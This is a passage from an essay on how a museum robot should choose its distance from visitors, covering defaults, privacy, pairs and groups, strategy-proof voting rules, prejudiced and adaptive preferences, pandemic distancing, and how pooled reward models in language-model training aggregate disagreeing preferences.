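A setting avoids most of these problems if people use it, but much of the evidence on defaults suggests that many won't. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. About 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up themselves.

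Office heating is a closer comparison than pensions, because people feel a cold room or a badly placed robot at once, while a pension is remote. In *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, Brown and colleagues (2013) lowered the default temperature in winter. Lowering it by 1 °C reduced the temperature that people chose by 0.38 °C on average, but lowering it by 2 °C had less effect, presumably because more people noticed the cold and turned the heating up. People seem to put up with a default unless it is very wrong.

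If that holds for robots, a setting that few people use can still reduce discomfort a lot. In the running example, if a random tenth of visitors set their own distance, average discomfort falls only from 19.7 to 18.4 points. If the tenth who are most uncomfortable do so, it falls to about 15.

Questions can also be made less tiresome to answer. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) had people rank robot behaviours. They argue that earlier methods chose questions for what the software would learn and overlooked what it was like to answer them. Their method offers options that people can easily tell apart, and users preferred it to the alternatives. For distance, that means asking a visitor to compare 90 and 150 cm rather than 100 and 105 cm, because people vary so much between attempts that a choice between the closer pair is mostly noise.

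Cass Sunstein's *Deciding by Default* (2013) discusses personalized defaults, which are starting points chosen to suit each individual, who can still change them. They fit people who differ better than a single default does, and they save people the effort of choosing. But they require collecting information about each person, which raises privacy questions. Past choices may also be a poor guide to what people want now, and people who never have to choose lose the chance to learn what they like.

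The five-week study gives the last objection some support, though the objection may seem too grand for a robot's stopping distance. People let the robots come closer once they had got used to them. A robot that always kept to a visitor's first answer would never detect that the visitor's preference had changed, and might even slow the change. Occasionally offering to come closer would deal with this, as long as the visitor can easily decline.

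### What a preferred distance gives away

A record of people's preferred distances also carries more personal information, because people with more social anxiety tend to want more space, as do people who were maltreated as children. An employer with a robot at reception could be tempted to treat an employee's preference for two metres as a sign of either.

The inference that a visitor is anxious would usually be wrong. Suppose that one visitor in ten is highly anxious, and that anxious visitors want 20 cm more than the others on average, with the same spread. If the museum flagged everyone who wanted more than 180 cm, only about a quarter of those flagged would be anxious. The museum would mislabel the rest, and the anxious visitors it flagged would lose control of information they may have told nobody. A survey of discomfort would not reveal this failure, because the robot may be standing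 in the right place.

The robot needs very little of this information. It can use a distance without a reason for it, and it doesn't need to keep the video from which it inferred the distance. A museum could store the distance on the visitor's ticket or audio guide, so the robot could read it on approach and keep no copy. Written rules like those of Sethuraman and colleagues let people check what the robot has stored about them, but a rule such as "keep two metres from this person when the lights are low" would reveal more to a stranger than a number would.

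## When several people share one distance

Suppose a couple stops the museum robot to ask for directions. One wants it 110 cm away and the other 135 cm. If they stay side by side, the robot can't satisfy both, even if it knows what each wants. Two people talking to each other have the same problem, because the distance between them is the same for both.

### A pair who want 110 and 135 cm

These wishes are close to the averages of the German and Japanese students in the running example, so such a pair is not unusual. The table applies the Mainz slopes to the two people in conversation.

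| Distance between them | Person who wants 110 cm | Person who wants 135 cm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm (smaller wish) | 0 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 122.5 cm (midpoint) | 5.8 | 16.9 | 22.6 |
| 128.6 cm (minimax) | 8.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| 135 cm (larger wish) | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

Each extra centimetre reduces one person's discomfort by 1.35 points and increases the other's by 0.46, so their total discomfort is lowest at 135 cm, the larger of their two preferred distances. Meeting halfway causes almost twice as much discomfort, 22.6 points, even though it sounds fair. Alternating daily between 110 cm and 135 cm also averages 22.6 points.

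The larger preferred distance is best only because the slopes are unequal. If they were equal, every distance from 110 to 135 cm would cause the same total discomfort. The calculation also compares one person's discomfort at each centimetre too far with another person's discomfort at each centimetre too close. If the person who wants 110 cm is hard of hearing and loses two points per centimetre, 110 cm becomes the best distance. The Mainz slopes are averages, so we can't use them to settle a dispute between two particular people.

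The preferred distances of two people picked at random from the running example differ by 38 cm on average. If each pair uses the larger of its two preferred distances, discomfort averages about 9 points per person, even though everyone's preference is known. That is more than the roughly 7 points that remained when a lone visitor gave the robot one direct answer. Pairs would also stand 142 cm apart on average, 19 cm farther than the average person wants.

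The same people feel most of this discomfort every time. The next table shows the average discomfort per conversation for someone who talks to many different people.

| Rule for each pair | Everyone | Someone who wants 70 cm | Someone who wants 170 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger wish | 8.8 | 25 | under 1 |
| Minimax | 13.1 | 19 | 17 |
| Midpoint | 17.3 | 13 | 33 |

Under the first rule, someone who likes to stand close has nearly every conversation at a distance that suits only the other person. The minimax distance spreads the discomfort much more evenly but increases it by about 4 points per person. That increase may be worth accepting among colleagues, who can't choose whom they talk to.

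### Whether a right gives the same answer

A right not to be intruded upon seems to support the wish for a larger distance without relying on slopes. If nobody may come closer to a person than that person allows, whoever wants 135 cm can veto 110 cm. The other person has no matching veto, because a right to keep people away doesn't include a right to have them near.

For this pair, respecting the right and minimizing the sum of discomfort both lead to a distance of 135 cm. If one person is hard of hearing, respecting the right still leads to 135 cm, but minimizing the sum leads to 110 cm.

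The veto is limited, however. The person who wants 135 cm may refuse to let anyone closer, but can't make anyone talk from that far away, and either person can leave. The right therefore determines what happens if they can't agree, but not which distance they should choose if both want to talk. A right to one's whole preferred distance is also hard to defend, as the case of the person who wants two metres on every side showed. If the right covers only about an arm's length, neither 110 nor 135 cm violates it, and the slopes are the only reason to choose 135 cm.

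The right may seem more powerful than it is because people who want more distance can usually get it themselves. They can step back without anyone's cooperation, while standing close requires the other person to stay put. Hall described travellers abroad who backed down a hallway while their hosts tried to close the gap. If the host wants 110 cm and the traveller wants 135 cm, each exchange of steps moves them 25 cm along the hallway. Once the traveller reaches the wall and can't step back any further, the host can close the distance to 110 cm.

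### What mixed pairs do

In Hasler and Friedman's virtual-world study, mixed pairs of East Asians and Europeans kept about the European distance. The limited evidence on pairs from different cultures therefore doesn't show that the person who wants more distance gets it. If the East Asians had wanted 135 cm and the Europeans 110 cm, this would be the worst outcome in the first table, with all of the discomfort on the East Asian side.

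But the East Asians may not have been uncomfortable. Hasler (2011) explains in *Intercultural Collaborative Learning in Virtual Worlds* that most participants used an identical cartoon avatar, and that their names gave some indication of where they came from. An East Asian student could have recognised a European partner by name and preferred a shorter distance with that partner. Researchers can't tell from an average distance whether the student preferred to be closer or reluctantly gave way. To find out, they would have to ask both members of a pair what distance they want with that partner, and then measure the distance they end up at.

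One side may also have cared more about the distance than the other. Hasler asked 86 students who had worked in international teams whether avatars were significant for working together. Asian students more often found them useful than useless, while European students more often found them useless. Someone who sees no point in an avatar may leave it wherever it happens to be.

*Virtual proxemics "in the wild"* (2026) examined one side of such an encounter by having 184 Japanese and Italian adults, recruited at public fairs, set their preferred distance from Asian and Caucasian figures in immersive virtual reality. The Japanese kept more distance than the Italians, the reverse of the order on a laptop screen. This suggests that a Japanese–Italian pair would often disagree, but the virtual figures had no preferences of their own, so the experiment can't show who would give way. People with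 a stronger implicit bias in favour of Caucasians also tended to keep Asian figures farther away than Caucasian ones, so some disagreements in mixed pairs may come from prejudice.

### Who should adapt

Training one person to adapt can please the other. Collett's Arab raters preferred Englishmen trained in what he took to be Arab nonverbal behaviour, and Sicorello and colleagues cite similar results by Dew and Ward (1993). In *Training University Police in Black-American Nonverbal Behaviors*, Garratt, Baxter and Rozelle (1981) taught two uniformed white university police officers two styles of standing interview. One used nonverbal behaviour and spacing typical of Black Americans, the other those typical of white Americans. Thirty Black male students experienced both styles and preferred the officer who used the Black American one, whether they judged him personally, socially or professionally.

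The students also tended to favour the more recent interview and one of the officers. With only two officers, individual manner could have influenced the results. As in Collett's experiment, the training covered more than distance.

These results measure how the other side responded, but not how hard adapting was for the Englishmen or the officers. If an Englishman wants 135 cm and moves in to 110 cm for his partner's sake, he takes on 34 points of discomfort to spare the partner 11.5. The partner's goodwill may be worth that discomfort to him. Practice may also make standing close easier, although it did little for Hall's anthropologist among the French.

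One side has a better reason to adapt in a police interview. When an officer questions a student, the student can't easily step back or leave, as people usually do when they want more room. The officer is also at work and can end the interview. These differences are reasons for the officer to adapt, whichever of the two wants more room.

The custom that guests follow local manners has the advantage that everyone knows it, but it puts the burden of adjusting on the guest. A tourist bears that burden for a week. Someone who emigrates from Kyoto to Mainz would bear it in nearly every conversation for years, much like the person in the second table who always gives way.

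Status can change the distance a person wants. In *Neural and behavioral alterations of a real-time interpersonal distance (IPD) development process*, Huang, Izumi and Suzukamo (2022) tested 38 students at Tohoku University in Japan, each with a teacher and with another student. In one task, the student and the partner alternated in adjusting the distance between them, with six turns each. The partner followed a script, sometimes moving to 50 to 100 cm away and sometimes to more than 120 cm.

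Across the tasks, the students stood farther from the teachers than from the other students. The partner's moves also affected where the students then stood, so a preference measured before an encounter may change once the other person moves. The teachers were about 60 and the other students in their early twenties, so age could explain the difference as well as status. Because the partners' moves were scripted, the experiment doesn't show whether a real teacher would make room for a student.

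People may also be able to resolve the conflict by adjusting their gaze or body angle instead of the distance. According to Argyle and Dean's 1965 equilibrium theory, people seek a certain level of intimacy and compensate when one of these behaviours pushes it too high or too low. A pair could then stand 110 cm apart but turn slightly aside, or stand 135 cm apart and look at each other more.

Older studies largely support this kind of compensation, but Sicorello and colleagues detected no effect of gaze on distance. The average distances for their German and Japanese students differed by 32 cm when the pictured person looked straight ahead and by 16 cm when the person looked down, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Pictures may also be less arousing than live faces. A mixed pair could easily try looking down at a map together, but it may not help.

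### Groups and bystanders

When the robot addresses several people standing together, stopping at the largest distance any of them wants doesn't always cause the least total discomfort. With three people, each centimetre beyond the second-largest preferred distance spares one person 1.35 points of discomfort and adds 0.92 in total for the other two, so the robot should still stop at the largest. With four people, each centimetre adds 1.38 points for the other three, and the second-largest becomes very slightly better. In large groups, the best distance approaches the 75th percentile of preferred distances. A right not to be intruded upon, however, would let the most sensitive person veto a closer distance in a group of any size.

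People talking in a circle can't set each distance separately. If six people stand in a ring with 120 cm between neighbours, those on opposite sides are 240 cm apart. Shrinking the ring until opposite people are 135 cm apart would leave only about 68 cm between neighbours. Someone who wants a lot of room can look for a gap in the ring, but no arrangement lets six people all stand equally far from one another.

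Unlike the people in the group, bystanders didn't choose to encounter the robot, and they gain nothing from having it near.

Suppose the robot stands between a visitor who wants it 110 cm away and a person resting on a bench, 220 cm from the visitor, who wants it 135 cm away. If the robot stands 110 cm from the visitor, it is 25 cm too close to the person on the bench. Moving towards the visitor doesn't reduce the total discomfort, because each centimetre adds 1.35 points for the visitor and removes the same amount for the person on the bench. The choice therefore has to be based on something other than the total. The visitor asked for help and can end the conversation, which is a good reason to put the discomfort on the visitor.

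In this case the robot can avoid the choice by moving about 30 degrees around the visitor, which keeps it 110 cm from the visitor and puts it 136 cm from the bench. A designer should therefore have the robot choose its position as well as its distance. This matters most to a museum guard posted beside the robot's usual stopping place, who would otherwise have the robot too close all day.

Meta's personal boundary, which is on by default between strangers, also gives extra protection to people who didn't choose an encounter. Under the rule Sharma announced, when two people have different settings, the larger distance applies, though people can choose between only two distances. Meta's current rules let phone users come close to each other but keep space between headset users and everyone else. That fits the argument from unequal slopes if an intrusion feels worse in a headset than on a phone,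 which seems likely.

### Single-peaked preferences

So far we have assumed that everyone's preferred distance is known. If the robot has to ask, people who must share one distance may have a reason to lie.

Whether people gain by lying depends partly on the shape of their preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite distance and likes distances less as they get farther from it in either direction. The V-shaped discomfort curve fits this description, as would a curved or lopsided one. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) credits Duncan Black with first studying such preferences, and notes that classic impossibility results about collective choice do not apply to them.

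The trouble they escape is easy to produce. Suppose that three visitors vote on whether the robot should stand at 110, 200 or 400 cm:

- The first likes 110 cm best, but would rather send the robot away to 400 cm than have it hover at 200 cm.
- The second prefers 200 cm, then 110 cm, then 400 cm.
- The third prefers 400 cm, then 200 cm, then 110 cm.

200 cm beats 110 cm, 400 cm beats 200 cm, and 110 cm beats 400 cm, each by two votes to one, so no distance beats both of the others. The first visitor causes the cycle because that visitor's preferences have two peaks, with both 110 cm and 400 cm preferred to 200 cm. Real visitors could well feel this way about a robot that hovers, so a designer shouldn't assume that each person's preferences have a single peak.

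Suppose each person has a favorite distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of people is odd, the median favorite wins a majority vote against any other distance. For example, if three visitors want 90, 110 and 150 cm, the two who want 110 and 150 cm prefer 110 cm to anything shorter, and the two who want 90 and 110 cm prefer it to anything longer.

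### Which rules reward exaggeration

The median also gives these visitors no reason to lie. If the one who wants 150 cm asks for 250 cm, the median is still 110 cm. As *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) explains, people can move the median only by claiming to be on the other side of it, which moves it away from what they want. A group can't all gain by lying together either. Here the visitors who want 90 and 150 cm want the median to move in opposite directions, and the third already gets the distance they want.

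The mean is easy to manipulate. It is about 117 cm if everyone is honest, but the visitor who wants 150 cm can raise it to 150 cm by asking for 250 cm. The visitor who wants 90 cm has the same incentive to ask for a distance near zero. If both exaggerate, the robot learns little about what either wants.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Best answer for the visitor who wants 150 cm | Result after that answer |
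|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 110 cm | 150 cm | 110 cm |
| Mean | 117 cm | 250 cm | 150 cm |
| Minimax | 135 cm | 170 cm | 150 cm |
| Least total discomfort | 150 cm | 150 cm | 150 cm |

The mean and the minimax distance each minimise some measure of the gap between the robot's distance and the distances people prefer, but under both rules people can gain by lying about their preference. Under the minimax rule, even the visitor whose preference is in the middle can gain. This visitor wants 110 cm but can bring the robot from 135 cm to 112 cm by asking for 0 cm.

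But not every cost-minimising rule has this fault. In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified all the rules that never reward a false answer when preferences are single-peaked. As *Strategy-Proof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions* (2013) restates his result, the rules of this kind that don't involve chance are, on a line, exactly the generalized medians. A generalized median that treats everyone alike is the median of people's answers and some fixed values that the designer sets beforehand. For example, if the designer adds two values of 10 m to the three visitors' answers, the median of all five numbers is the visitors' largest wish.

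A rule that always picks the answer at a certain rank, such as the largest of three or the 75th percentile, therefore gives people no reason to exaggerate their preferred distance. This includes the rule for least total discomfort, as long as the designer fixes the slopes in advance. If the robot also asks how strongly people feel, they have a reason to lie again. The visitor who wants 90 cm could bring the robot from 150 cm to 90 cm by claiming to mind each extra centimetre six times as much as the average person does.

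Choosing the largest wish instead of the median reduces total discomfort for these three visitors from 63 to 46 points. The worst-off visitor then has 28 points, compared with 21 under the minimax rule if everyone is honest. The extra 7 points seem acceptable in exchange for a rule under which nobody can gain by lying.

Using the largest distance anyone requests still leaves the robot vulnerable to mistakes and jokes. If a child asks for five metres, the robot would move five metres away, whereas one strange answer would hardly change the median. A fixed upper limit of, say, 180 cm solves most of this problem without rewarding lies, because someone who wants more than 180 cm gains nothing by giving a false answer.

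Shrinkage can reward exaggeration even when the robot serves only one person. In the running example, shrinkage and the extra margin make the robot stop at 101 cm when a visitor asks for 90 cm. A visitor who wants 90 cm and knows this can ask for 77 cm. If the robot stops exactly where each visitor asks, within fixed limits, visitors do best by asking for the distance they want, and average discomfort rises only from 6.6 to about 8.7 points. None of the distance experiments gave participants a reason to exaggerate, so it is unclear how many visitors would.

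## When a preferred distance should not simply be granted

The museum may have a reason not to grant visitors' preferred distances, even when they state them honestly. Averaging and adapting both treat the measured preference as the target, but one person may want more room from a stranger because of the stranger's race, and another may accept very little because nobody has ever offered more. In an epidemic, two people who are comfortable 80 cm apart can also spread an infection that one of them later passes to someone outside the room.

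### Distances that follow prejudice

Suppose the museum fits its robot with a screen so that human guides working from home can talk to visitors. A visitor's distance from the robot is then also a distance from a person, and visitors may want to stay farther from some guides than from others.

McCall lists studies in which people's avoidance revealed prejudice about disability (Worthington, 1974), obesity and ethnicity. The one on ethnicity, a 1997 experiment by Dovidio and others, is not a study of distance. As Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002), in *Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction*, describe it, white participants with more implicit prejudice blinked more and made less eye contact with a Black partner than with a white one. (Implicit prejudice means automatic negative associations, which researchers usually infer from how quickly people pair faces with good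 and bad words.)

In *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974), white interviewers questioned trained Black and white job applicants. The interviewers kept more physical distance from the Black applicants, made more speech errors with them and ended their interviews sooner.

Amodio and Devine (2006), in *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, tested 21 students several weeks after measuring their implicit bias. Each student waited in a row of eight chairs, where a coat and backpack on the first chair supposedly belonged to a Black partner. On average, the students sat 1.7 chairs away. Those with stronger negative associations sat farther away, and the associations accounted for about 19% of the variation in distance. No student waited near a white partner's belongings, so the experiment can't show how much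 of the distance had to do with race.

Virtual reality allows a cleaner comparison, because the figures can differ in little except their features. Dutch participants in *Virtual Prejudice* (2008) kept farther from avatars with Moroccan features than from white ones, and their implicit associations affected the size of the difference. In the August 2026 experiment *Surrogate bias*, white men who scored high on a questionnaire about disgust towards other groups kept African female avatars about 9 cm farther away than white female ones. Their scores made no such difference for male avatars. The setting was also unusual, because the avatars wore only underwear and the men had already watched them caress the virtual body that stood in for their own.

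The evidence on facial disfigurement conflicts. In *The Effect of Facial Disfigurement on the Proxemic Behavior of the General Public* (Rumsey, Bull and Gahagan, 1982), 450 pedestrians in a busy street stood farther from a woman when she wore make-up that imitated a birthmark or scars. Roberts and Gierasch (2013), in *The Effect of Visible Facial Difference on Personal Space*, repeated the test with 408 pedestrians at a crossing in Adelaide. People stood 128 cm from the woman when she wore no make-up, 120 cm when she had a scar and 140 cm when she had a birthmark, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

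Roberts and Gierasch suggest that Australians have become more accepting, or more careful not to show prejudice. There may also be a real gap of about 12 cm that the test was too imprecise to detect. In any case, a designer shouldn't assume that people still behave as Londoners did in 1982.

### What the distance does to the other person

Suppose a visitor wants 110 cm from a white guide and 135 cm from a Black one. A robot that adapts to each person will learn both distances and reduce the visitor's discomfort to zero with either guide, so there is no problem by the measure used so far.

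A distance based on the average has a similar problem. Suppose a fifth of the people in the running example want 40 cm more from Black guides than from white ones, while everyone else makes no distinction. If the museum computes the best distance for each guide, the robot stops at 145 cm when a white guide is on the screen and at about 155 cm when a Black guide is. The robot then stops farther from every visitor when the guide is Black, because one visitor in five is prejudiced.

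The visitors' ratings don't measure the harm to the guides. In a second experiment, Word and colleagues trained interviewers to treat some white applicants roughly as interviewers had treated Black applicants in the first. Judges rated these applicants as more nervous and less competent than those who were treated as white applicants had been. They also kept more distance and found the interviewers less friendly. Distance was only one part of the treatment, so its own effect is unclear. But a guide whom the robot holds back from visitors might well give worse tours and receive worse reviews, which would then seem to justify the distance.

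### External and antisocial preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known reason for leaving such preferences out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. Adding up preferences seems fair because it counts everybody equally. But if healthy racists want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a Black patient who needs it more, counting their wishes makes the Black patient's chance of treatment depend on what others think of him. The sum then no longer treats people as equals.

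Dworkin discussed a white law student who would rather have white classmates. The preference is about the student's own life, but the student would not have it without contempt for Black people, so Dworkin called it parasitic on an external preference. The same may be true of the visitor who wants 25 cm more distance from Black guides, even though that wish concerns the visitor's own comfort.

In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, attacked the part of this argument that describes counting external preferences as a form of double counting. He replied that each racist's wish counts only once, as that racist's, and that leaving it out would mean counting some people as less than one. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. But the patient's complaint doesn't depend on the arithmetic, because he loses the medicine through other people's contempt however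 many times it is counted.

John Harsanyi excluded a narrower set of preferences, the antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argued that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

Few visitors who stand back from a guide with a scarred face feel malice. Harsanyi's second filter excludes some of their preferences, because it counts only those people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A preference based on the belief that a birthmark is contagious would fail this test. But the preference of someone who knows the birthmark is harmless and still feels uneasy passes both filters, even though the guide then has to work from farther away.

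### Laundering preferences without judging motives

The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering" in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished input filters, which remove some preferences before anyone adds them up, from output filters such as rights, which block certain results whatever the preferences were. Goodin thought that respect for people could justify input filters. People often have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Similarly, a visitor who is ashamed of flinching at a guide's face might be glad if the robot ignored the flinch.

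One objection to an input filter is that the system has to judge its users' motives, and distance is poor evidence of motive. Conigliaro, Cullerton and colleagues (1989), in *Stigmatizing Artifacts And Their Effect On Personal-Space*, found that people gave more room to someone with a white cane. The extra room could reflect aversion, but it could equally be a courtesy, since the person needs space to swing the cane.

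Even keeping away from Black people can have a motive other than hostility. In *The Space Between Us*, Goff, Steele and Davies (2008) asked 82 white male students at Stanford to arrange three chairs for a conversation with two partners they had seen only in photographs. The researchers measured how far each student sat from both partners, adjusting for how widely he spread the three chairs. Students who expected to discuss racial profiling scored 38.5 with Black partners and 37.7 with white partners. Those who expected to discuss love and relationships with Black partners scored 37.5.

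Goff and colleagues thought the students were afraid of seeming racist. In a second experiment, with 47 students, they told some to read out an assigned opinion on racial profiling and said their partners would know it was assigned. These students sat no farther from Black partners than from white ones (34.7 against 35.6). Students who had to give their own opinions again sat farther from Black partners (37.5 against 34.7). Neither questionnaires about prejudice nor a test of implicit bias predicted the distance.

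This last result is weak evidence, because 47 students in four conditions are too few to detect a moderate correlation, and Amodio and Devine did find a correlation between implicit bias and distance. But dislike alone does not easily explain why the distance changed when students read an assigned opinion. A robot that classified everyone who stood back as prejudiced would probably include some people who were mainly worried about seeming racist.

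The robot would also sometimes be wrong by chance. If a person's stopping distance has a standard deviation of 12 cm between attempts, the difference between two attempts has a standard deviation of about 17 cm. About 30% of visitors with no bias would then stop a Black guide at least 9 cm farther away than a white one, based on one attempt with each.

Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate personal from external preferences in practice, and he regarded rights as the solution. For the robot, that means an output filter. The robot may learn how much room a visitor wants, but it must keep the same distance from that visitor whichever guide is on the screen. It doesn't need to know why anyone stands back, so it doesn't store guesses about visitors' motives.

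The visitor who prefers 110 cm with white guides and 135 cm with Black guides now gets one distance for all guides. If the visitor meets Black and white guides equally often, the larger distance again causes the least discomfort, all of it in conversations with white guides. The visitor therefore bears the burden of the difference instead of the guides. The visitor can still step back from a particular guide, but the robot no longer does it for the visitor.

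### Preferences formed under constraint or fear

Some preferences are suspect because of what they do to the person who has them. The social theorist Jon Elster began *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person comes to want less because less is available, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to want what one can get, which he thought compatible with freedom.

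The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and violence in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, a woman she met in India, had stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and seems to have thought the beatings were bad but part of a woman's lot. If we judge a life only by whether people get what they want, someone resigned to being beaten counts as doing well. Nussbaum therefore proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, whether or not they ask for them. One is bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault.

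Both writers were concerned with people who ask for too little. The closest case in the museum is an attendant in a cramped cloakroom who says that a robot 60 cm away is fine. Perhaps the attendant likes company, or perhaps nobody has ever had more than 60 cm in that cloakroom. A per-person record would be the same in either case, and a robot using it would also keep only 60 cm from the attendant in a hall with plenty of room.

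Uma Narayan objects to how readily outsiders make such diagnoses. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), she discusses veiled women in a secluded Sufi community in Old Delhi, who know that the veil is hot and restricts their movement but also value the standing it gives them. She describes them as bargaining within limits they did not choose, and thinks it insulting to treat them as dupes. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), also denies that people with adaptive preferences have generally lost the ability to judge for themselves. She treats a suspect preference as a reason to talk to people about what they want rather than as permission to decide for them.

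The critics seem right on this point, at least for anything as easy to change as a robot's distance. The museum can offer the attendant more room and ask again after a week. If the attendant then chooses 110 cm, the earlier answer reflected the cloakroom. If the answer is still 60 cm, the museum has no good reason to overrule it.

Wanting more space out of fear is different. Someone who survived an attack may want two metres from every stranger, when they would otherwise have wanted one. The attack wronged them, but their wish is not adaptive in Elster's sense, because they haven't given up on something out of reach. Granting the wish also doesn't reduce their bodily integrity. A robot that came closer on the grounds that the fear was not really the person's own would intrude on someone who has already suffered a much worse intrusion.

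Fear can still keep people from things they value. A visitor at two metres may miss half of what the robot says, and someone who always keeps away from strangers may never find out that most are harmless. That is another reason for the robot to offer occasionally to come closer. Removing the fear is up to the visitor, perhaps with a therapist, and a museum robot should not secretly try to do it.

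### One metre and two metres

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments told people to stay 1 or 2 m apart to slow the spread of infection. They could not have arrived at these distances by surveying people about what felt comfortable.

If two colleagues each want to stand 80 cm apart, every rule in the earlier sections that starts from their wishes puts them at that distance, where neither is uncomfortable. If one infects the other, who then infects a parent at home, those rules don't count the parent's illness. Asking the parent for a preferred distance wouldn't help, since the parent was never part of the conversation.

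A population average would count the parent only as one more person with a preference for standing near or far. It would also give different countries different rules against the same virus. Creighton and colleagues compared average preferred distances in 22 European countries with the World Health Organization's minimum of 1 m. The average distance from strangers was close to 1 m or above it in ten countries, but the average distance from acquaintances reached 1 m only in Hungary and Estonia. A rule based on these averages would have let people stand closer together in Greece than in Hungary, although droplets travel just as far in both countries.

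The right distance depends on how the disease spreads. Gokmen and colleagues note that the 2 m rule assumed transmission by droplets, and that a virus that also travels in fine airborne particles requires more distance. If that is correct, 2 m was too short, even though nearly everybody in the running example would find it too long.

Preferences still matter as a cost. Suppose that people in the running example would otherwise all get the distance they want, and that a rule forbids anything shorter than a minimum. A minimum of 1 m affects only the 25% who want to be closer, and it adds about 2.3 points of discomfort on average. A minimum of 2 m affects 99% and adds about 35.6 points, roughly fifteen times as much. That can't show which minimum is right, but a government that chooses 2 m should expect a much larger benefit from it. (Preferences also lengthened during the pandemic, which would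 have made either rule easier to bear.)

Creighton and colleagues similarly use the data to argue that a distancing rule requires a bigger change of habits in some countries than in others, so governments should direct their efforts accordingly. They warn that the virus doesn't necessarily spread less in countries where people already stand far apart.

Gokmen and colleagues found that COVID-19 cases initially grew more slowly in countries where people prefer longer distances, so they recommended earlier and harsher measures for countries where people stand close. The correlation is too weak a basis for that recommendation, since preferred distance was the only predictor in each analysis. They also measured growth from the day of each country's hundredth case to 7 April 2020, so countries that reached a hundred cases early had more time for lockdowns to lower their average growth, whatever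 distance people preferred.

Preferred distances from strangers, acquaintances and close persons each predicted growth when considered separately. Because these three national averages rise and fall together, the result can't show which kind of contact matters. Even if standing farther apart did slow the virus, comparing national habits wouldn't show whether the rule should be 1 m, 2 m or something else.

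### Whose interest, and who bears the cost

A designer can handle most of these cases without judging anyone's character by asking whose interest a distance serves and who bears its cost.

| Distance | Whose interest it serves | Who bears the cost | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frightened visitor asks for 2 m | the visitor | mainly the visitor, who hears less | grant it |
| The robot gives a visitor with a white cane extra room | the visitor, if the room is useful | the same visitor, if it isn't | let the visitor decide |
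| A visitor wants more room from Black guides | the visitor | the guides | use one distance for all guides |
| An attendant accepts 60 cm in a cramped cloakroom | the museum, which saves space | perhaps the attendant | offer more room and ask again |
| Visitors must stay 2 m apart in an epidemic | anyone who could catch the disease | people who want to stand closer | decide from evidence on infection |

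A request should not be refused merely because granting it burdens someone else. Two people in conversation nearly always make each other somewhat uncomfortable, and a person who wants 135 cm does nothing wrong by asking for it from someone who wants 110 cm. The guides have a stronger complaint, since they face extra distance from one visitor after another because of their race, in a job where this can damage their reputation.

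The test gives a less comfortable answer when a visitor fears a group. Suppose a visitor who was once attacked by a man wants 160 cm from male guides and 100 cm from female ones. If the robot had to use one distance for all guides, it would stay at 160 cm, and the visitor would lose about 28 points in every conversation with a female guide. That is a lot to ask of someone who has done nothing wrong, but separate distances would penalize male guides for another man's crime. The museum could avoid the choice by letting any visitor replace the guide's face and voice with written directions on the screen.

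## What carries over to preferences learned by language models

People differ about what makes a language model's answer good, so developers have to combine preferences much as the museum robot's designer does. They ask people which of two answers to the same question is better and train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people choose. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

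| Rule for the robot | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| single distance | one reward fitted to everybody's choices |
| cautious default | training that protects the group with the worst results |
| group default | a separate reward for each group |
| per-person adaptation | a separate reward for each person |

Standard training uses one pooled reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats people as interchangeable and their disagreements as random error.

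### What pooled comparisons add up to

The usual reward model assumes that if two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the share of people who choose the first is

e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If the first answer scores one point higher, the prediction is that 73% of people will choose it. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares fit people's choices as well as possible.

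When people really disagree, often no set of scores fits every comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

The proof is short. At the best fit, raising or lowering one answer's score can't improve the result. This requires the answer's average predicted share to equal its average actual share. Because the predicted share rises with the score, an answer that people prefer more often on average must have a higher score. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer.)

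If the museum asks the five visitors who want the robot at 70, 90, 100, 120 and 170 cm to choose between 100 and 120 cm, three choose 100 cm, so under this rule a reward model would score it higher. But under the Mainz slopes, 100 cm causes 139.9 points of discomfort in total and 120 cm only 113.5. The comparisons record which distance each visitor prefers but not by how much.

Now suppose the museum also offers 122 and 124 cm.

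| Distance | Borda count with two options | Borda count with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 60% | 60% |
| 120 cm | 40% | 67% |
| 122 cm | not offered | 47% |
| 124 cm | not offered | 27% |

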